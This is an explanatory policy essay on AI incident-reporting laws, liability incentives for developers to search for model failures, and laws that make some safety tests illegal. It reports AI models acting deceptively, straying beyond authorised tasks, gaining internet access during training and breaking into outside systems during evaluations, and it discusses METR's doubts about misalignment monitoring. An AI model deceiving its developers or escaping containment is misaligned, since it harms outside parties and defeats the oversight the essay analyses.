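California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives them 72 hours after determining that one has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would begin once the developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A developer whose logs contained such facts therefore couldn't delay its report by declining to conclude that there had been an incident. But a developer that kept no logs and received no complaints would still have nothing to report.

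LawAI recommends closing this gap in California by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting through willful blindness. It also recommends requiring them to report near misses and to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

California's rules on risks from internal use have a similar gap. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks, but LawAI notes that the duty covers only the assessments they choose to carry out. A developer can therefore tell the state less by assessing its models less thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act would also require quarterly summaries, but the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation as well, to assess their safety work, including their internal use of models, at least every six months. This requirement would apply to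 developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

That organisation would have to list any limits on its access, which would make it harder to hide a weak search. The government could not release the organisation's reports under freedom of information law, although this alone would not keep them out of a private lawsuit. A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

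These federal rules may never take effect. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before a House committee, which received it in July. The sponsors want a single national reporting standard instead of differing state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), so the bill could displace stricter rules that a state adopted later.

A legislature could also make reporting less risky. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and shielding developers from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government database that accepts anonymous reports and sends useful findings back to the industry. Under either proposal, a developer that mainly feared private lawsuits would still have little reason to report unless the law also restricted the use of reports in court.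 That restriction would help developers at the expense of the people they injured.

### Developers that found problems and acted

Some developers have looked for failures and held back releases because of what they found. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

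A week earlier, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

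OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment testing is good evidence against the idea that developers generally prefer not to know about model failures. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid damaging records, it could have run fewer tests and released the model on time. But once a developer has recorded a bad result, liability gives it a strong reason not to release the model, because a jury could later see that result. The decision is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds to bad results than of how hard it looks for them.

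A review of Anthropic's work is less reassuring about how well developers look for failures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions.

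METR thought the claim was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A court that relied on the public report might therefore have given Anthropic too much credit for its search. But Anthropic chose to show METR the unfavourable examples, which a company mainly concerned with avoiding evidence would be unlikely to do.

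### Why the effect of liability is hard to isolate

Developers have many reasons besides liability to look for model failures. A model that gets onto the internet during training can damage its developer's own systems, and customers won't pay for an agent that ignores instructions. The AI Act requires testing regardless of the liability rules. By the time OpenAI announced its new controls, state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. Any of these reasons could explain OpenAI's decisions.

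Researchers also lack a good comparison group. The leading developers sell similar products in the same countries, so they face much the same law. None has yet worked for long under a rule that shifts the burden of proof for AI. The EU's revised product liability directive only starts to apply in December 2026. Some countries will adopt it later than others, but a developer usually tests a model once for all of Europe, so its testing is unlikely to vary by country.

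A better study might compare testing for different kinds of harm. If the directive's presumptions encourage testing, developers should start to test more for agents that delete family photographs, which the directive covers, than for agents that steal money, which it doesn't. Researchers could look for this difference in system cards before and after December 2026. But developers don't publish every test they run, and they might change what they publish instead of what they test.

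### When the test itself is illegal

Some laws more directly discourage developers from looking for failures, by making certain tests a possible crime. The clearest example is testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because a red-teamer who succeeds has created an illegal image.

American federal law prohibits knowingly possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defence, but a thorough test could easily produce more. How far the law can constitutionally cover images that show no real child is disputed, but few developers would risk prosecution to find out.

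Developers can use substitutes for direct testing, such as checking separately whether a model will generate pictures of children and whether it will generate sexual images of adults. A model that does both can probably combine them, but these tests don't show whether its safeguards would stop it. A developer can also search its training data for known illegal images, which reduces the risk but doesn't measure what remains.

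In November 2025 the British government proposed a more direct solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The government said testers could also check for safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The proposal permits these tests but doesn't require them, so a developer could still avoid finding out what its models can produce.

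Computer crime law raises a similar problem for tests of hacking ability. LawAI notes that AI agents have repeatedly broken into outside systems during evaluations and training, and argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, might apply. Intent would be hard to establish, because a developer whose agent escapes from a test did not mean to attack anyone. LawAI wants prosecutors to try the argument and Congress to extend the law to developers and deployers that recklessly cause such break-ins.

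A recklessness standard would encourage developers to build stronger barriers around their tests, which is sensible after the attack on Hugging Face, but it could also discourage them from measuring their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, and a developer that has measured those skills is more aware than one that hasn't. If the model later breaks into a customer's network, the measurements could support a criminal charge. Congress could reduce this legal risk by treating proper containment and testing as a defence.

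Existing protection for security researchers only partly solves the problem. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. The policy suits a researcher who carefully probes a system for flaws, but it may not cover a developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into someone else's servers. It also doesn't stop the servers' owner from suing.

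Because of these restrictions, a burden-shifting rule may require a developer to prove that it looked for a danger when looking was illegal. A court could accept lawful substitutes as adequate, but developers would not know in advance which ones. A legislature could avoid this problem by authorising the necessary tests before it holds developers responsible for not running them.
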